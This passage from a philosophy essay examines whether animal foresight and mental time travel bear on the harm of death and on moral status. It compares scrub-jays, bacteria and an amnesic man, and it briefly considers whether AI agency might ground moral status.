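It is less clear that such preferences make death bad. McMahan (1992), in *Preferences, Death, and Killing*, discusses Bernard Williams's view that only some desires give a person a reason to go on living. A patient who wants painkillers for tomorrow's operation wants them only on the assumption that she will be alive, and dying tonight would remove the need. Her desire to see her daughter grow up is different, because it gives her a reason to stay alive. A jay that stores nuts for the morning seems like the patient who wants painkillers. Psychologists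 test for foresight by checking whether an animal provides for a later need. Death makes the desire to meet such a need pointless, so a jay could pass every such test without having any desire that gives it a reason to live.

The philosopher Gary Varner gives planning a more direct role. According to Berkey's (2012) review of his book, *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition*, Varner distinguishes persons, who can tell the story of their own lives, from "near-persons", who have a conscious sense of their past and future, and from merely sentient animals. Near-persons can look forward to experiences and dread them. They can also plan more than a few moments ahead, so they have more desires that others can frustrate. Varner counts scrub-jays as near-persons.

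In *Far-Persons*, Comstock (2017) adds a category for animals such as pigs, whose goals he thinks last only minutes. He holds that even near-persons plan no further than their next sleep. That limit is hard to reconcile with the breakfast experiment, in which jays cached food in the evening for a morning when they would be hungry. If the jays used foresight, they looked further ahead than his near-persons can. Otherwise, the experiment is no evidence that they plan at all.

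### Discounting an animal's future

McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, argues that death harms an individual more the more good life she loses, and the more strongly she is psychologically connected at death to the future self who would have enjoyed it. Farmers usually kill pigs at about six months, although pigs can live for about fifteen years. A pig killed at that age loses most of its life, but McMahan thinks most animals live largely in the present, so the loss counts for much less than its length suggests.

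Suppose we multiply each future good or harm by a number between 0 and 1 that represents the strength of this connection. An animal has a fatal illness, and the only treatment that can save it would cause 10 units of suffering this week but let it enjoy 100 units of happiness years later. If its connection to that later time is 0.05, the happiness counts for only 5, so it would be better to let the animal die. Now suppose that saving it would instead bring 10 units of happiness this week and 100 units of suffering years later. The suffering counts for only 5, so we should save the animal, even though the life ahead of it would contain far more suffering than happiness.

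McMahan admits that this second result is counterintuitive, and he tries to avoid it by adding a view about the ethics of causing individuals to exist. He has a better answer to Elizabeth Harman's case, in which a horse can have surgery and suffer for two weeks, or go without it and suffer much more in five years. The horse will be alive in five years either way, and its interest in avoiding pain will be strong then. An owner who cares about the horse at both times should therefore choose the surgery.

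The connection McMahan has in mind doesn't require planning. He says that newly existing humans lack it because they have no desires or intentions about their future and won't remember their present experience. A later memory of the present can thus provide part of the connection. A jay that hides nuts today and recovers them tomorrow is connected to its earlier self in one respect, even if it never pictured tomorrow while hiding them.

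*Animals, mental time travel and the harm of death* raises two objections to all these arguments. The first is that the evidence is too uncertain to say whether a given species can imagine its own future. Giving animals the benefit of the doubt doesn't solve this, because the more species have some form of the ability, the more it probably varies, and the less sure we can be that it supports desires or projects as it does in people. The second is that people rely on imagining their futures less than the arguments assume. A woman can spend years restoring a boat without often picturing it finished, and an animal may be able to pursue a long project in a similar way.

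On Thomas Nagel's account, death is bad because it deprives an individual of a good life. This doesn't require desires about the future, so a fish that never looks ahead still loses whatever pleasant years it would have had. McMahan objects that on such a view the worst possible death would come immediately after an individual begins to exist. If we begin to exist at conception, dying as a newly fertilised egg would be a greater misfortune for the one who dies than dying at twenty. This is a strong objection to measuring the harm only by the amount of life lost, but it doesn't show that the fish loses nothing.

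### Pain needs no foresight

A being that feels pain can be wronged by someone who causes it pain, whatever we conclude about death. McMahan does not discount an animal's present suffering because the animal is only weakly connected to its future, and Tooley holds that torturing a kitten is wrong even if the kitten has no concept of itself. *Self-awareness and personhood in non-human animals* likewise holds that a being can suffer in ways that matter morally without being self-aware, though self-awareness may add further ways to suffer.

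Looking ahead can also reduce suffering. A woman at the dentist knows that the drilling will stop in a minute, while a dog at the vet may not have that comfort. But unlike the dog, she may have dreaded the appointment all week. An animal with less foresight therefore doesn't necessarily suffer less from a procedure.

### Goals and agency without feeling

Some philosophers hold that a being can have moral status without feeling anything. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that all living things count morally because they have needs and can be better or worse off. He argued that the capacity to feel is only one of the ways some of them meet those needs. Paul Taylor similarly described each organism as a centre of life that pursues its own good in its own way.

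These views do not require the individual to be future-sensitive. *E. coli* prepares for low oxygen when it warms up, but a bacterium that reacted only once the oxygen had fallen would have an equally good claim to moral status, since it too is organised to keep itself alive. These views must still explain why Tooley's machine doesn't qualify. Taylor answered that a machine's goals come from its makers, while an organism's goals are its own. This answer works for a thermostat but is less convincing for a network that acquired its goals in training, because the bacterium also got its goals from a process it didn't control, natural selection.

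In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues suggest that an AI system might deserve moral consideration because it is conscious, or because it is a sufficiently robust agent, able for example to set goals and plan how to reach them. They don't claim to know that agency is enough without consciousness, but they think the possibility is realistic enough that developers should prepare for it.

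One reason to think that sensitivity to consequences could matter morally without consciousness is that we seem to owe people some respect for their choices apart from how they feel. Many people think it is wrong to break a promise to a dying man, even though he will never find out. But he was a conscious person who cared about the promise, and that may be why it matters. A conventional chess program also compares the results of its possible moves, and hardly anyone thinks we wrong it by switching it off when it is winning.

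If agency does matter, then how a system chooses is important. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn from reward can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons. A system with cached values picks an action because its stored value is higher, whereas one that searches picks an action because of its predicted consequences. Butlin's argument concerns agency and doesn't by itself establish moral status. Applying it also requires looking inside the system, since the Sokoban agent had no explicit model of the game but seems to have learned to plan.

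### A bacterium, a jay and a man with amnesia

The views differ on the moral status of a gut bacterium, a caching jay and K.C., the man who could choose sensibly between immediate and later rewards but could not imagine his own future.

| Possible ground of moral status | Bacterium | Jay | K.C. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling pain or pleasure | No good evidence | Probably | Yes |
| Concept of oneself as lasting through time | No | Unknown | Apparently |
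| Desires about the future | No | Only if it represents later food | Yes |
| Psychological connection to one's future | No | Some, through memory | Depends on what counts |
| Organisation that serves one's own good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency | Not through individual learning | At least minimal | Yes |

Only the views of Goodpaster and Taylor clearly give the bacterium moral status, and neither forbids antibiotics. Goodpaster separated whether a being counts from how much it counts, so a bacterium could matter too little to affect any practical decision.

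The disputed caching experiments bear much more on how bad a jay's death would be than on whether it is wrong to hurt one. Varner argues that jays can feel pain because their physiology and reactions to injury are similar to ours, and this argument probably applies to all vertebrates, including those that never store food.

K.C. is the hardest case for anyone who bases the harm of death on mental time travel. By that standard, he was less connected to his future than a jay with foresight would be. Yet he understood that he would be the one to receive the money next month, and he sometimes preferred to wait for it. Most people would think his death was as serious a harm as anyone else's. McMahan can agree if lasting beliefs, preferences and character also count as psychological connections. But many animals have lasting preferences too, so their deaths would then matter more than he suggests.

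Varner has another way to protect K.C. He holds that everyday moral rules should be simple, and Berkey reports that Varner thinks good rules can give merely sentient humans more weight than other merely sentient beings. Such a rule would protect K.C. no matter how little he could imagine. But it would protect him because the rule has good results overall, whereas the more natural reason not to kill him is what he himself would lose.
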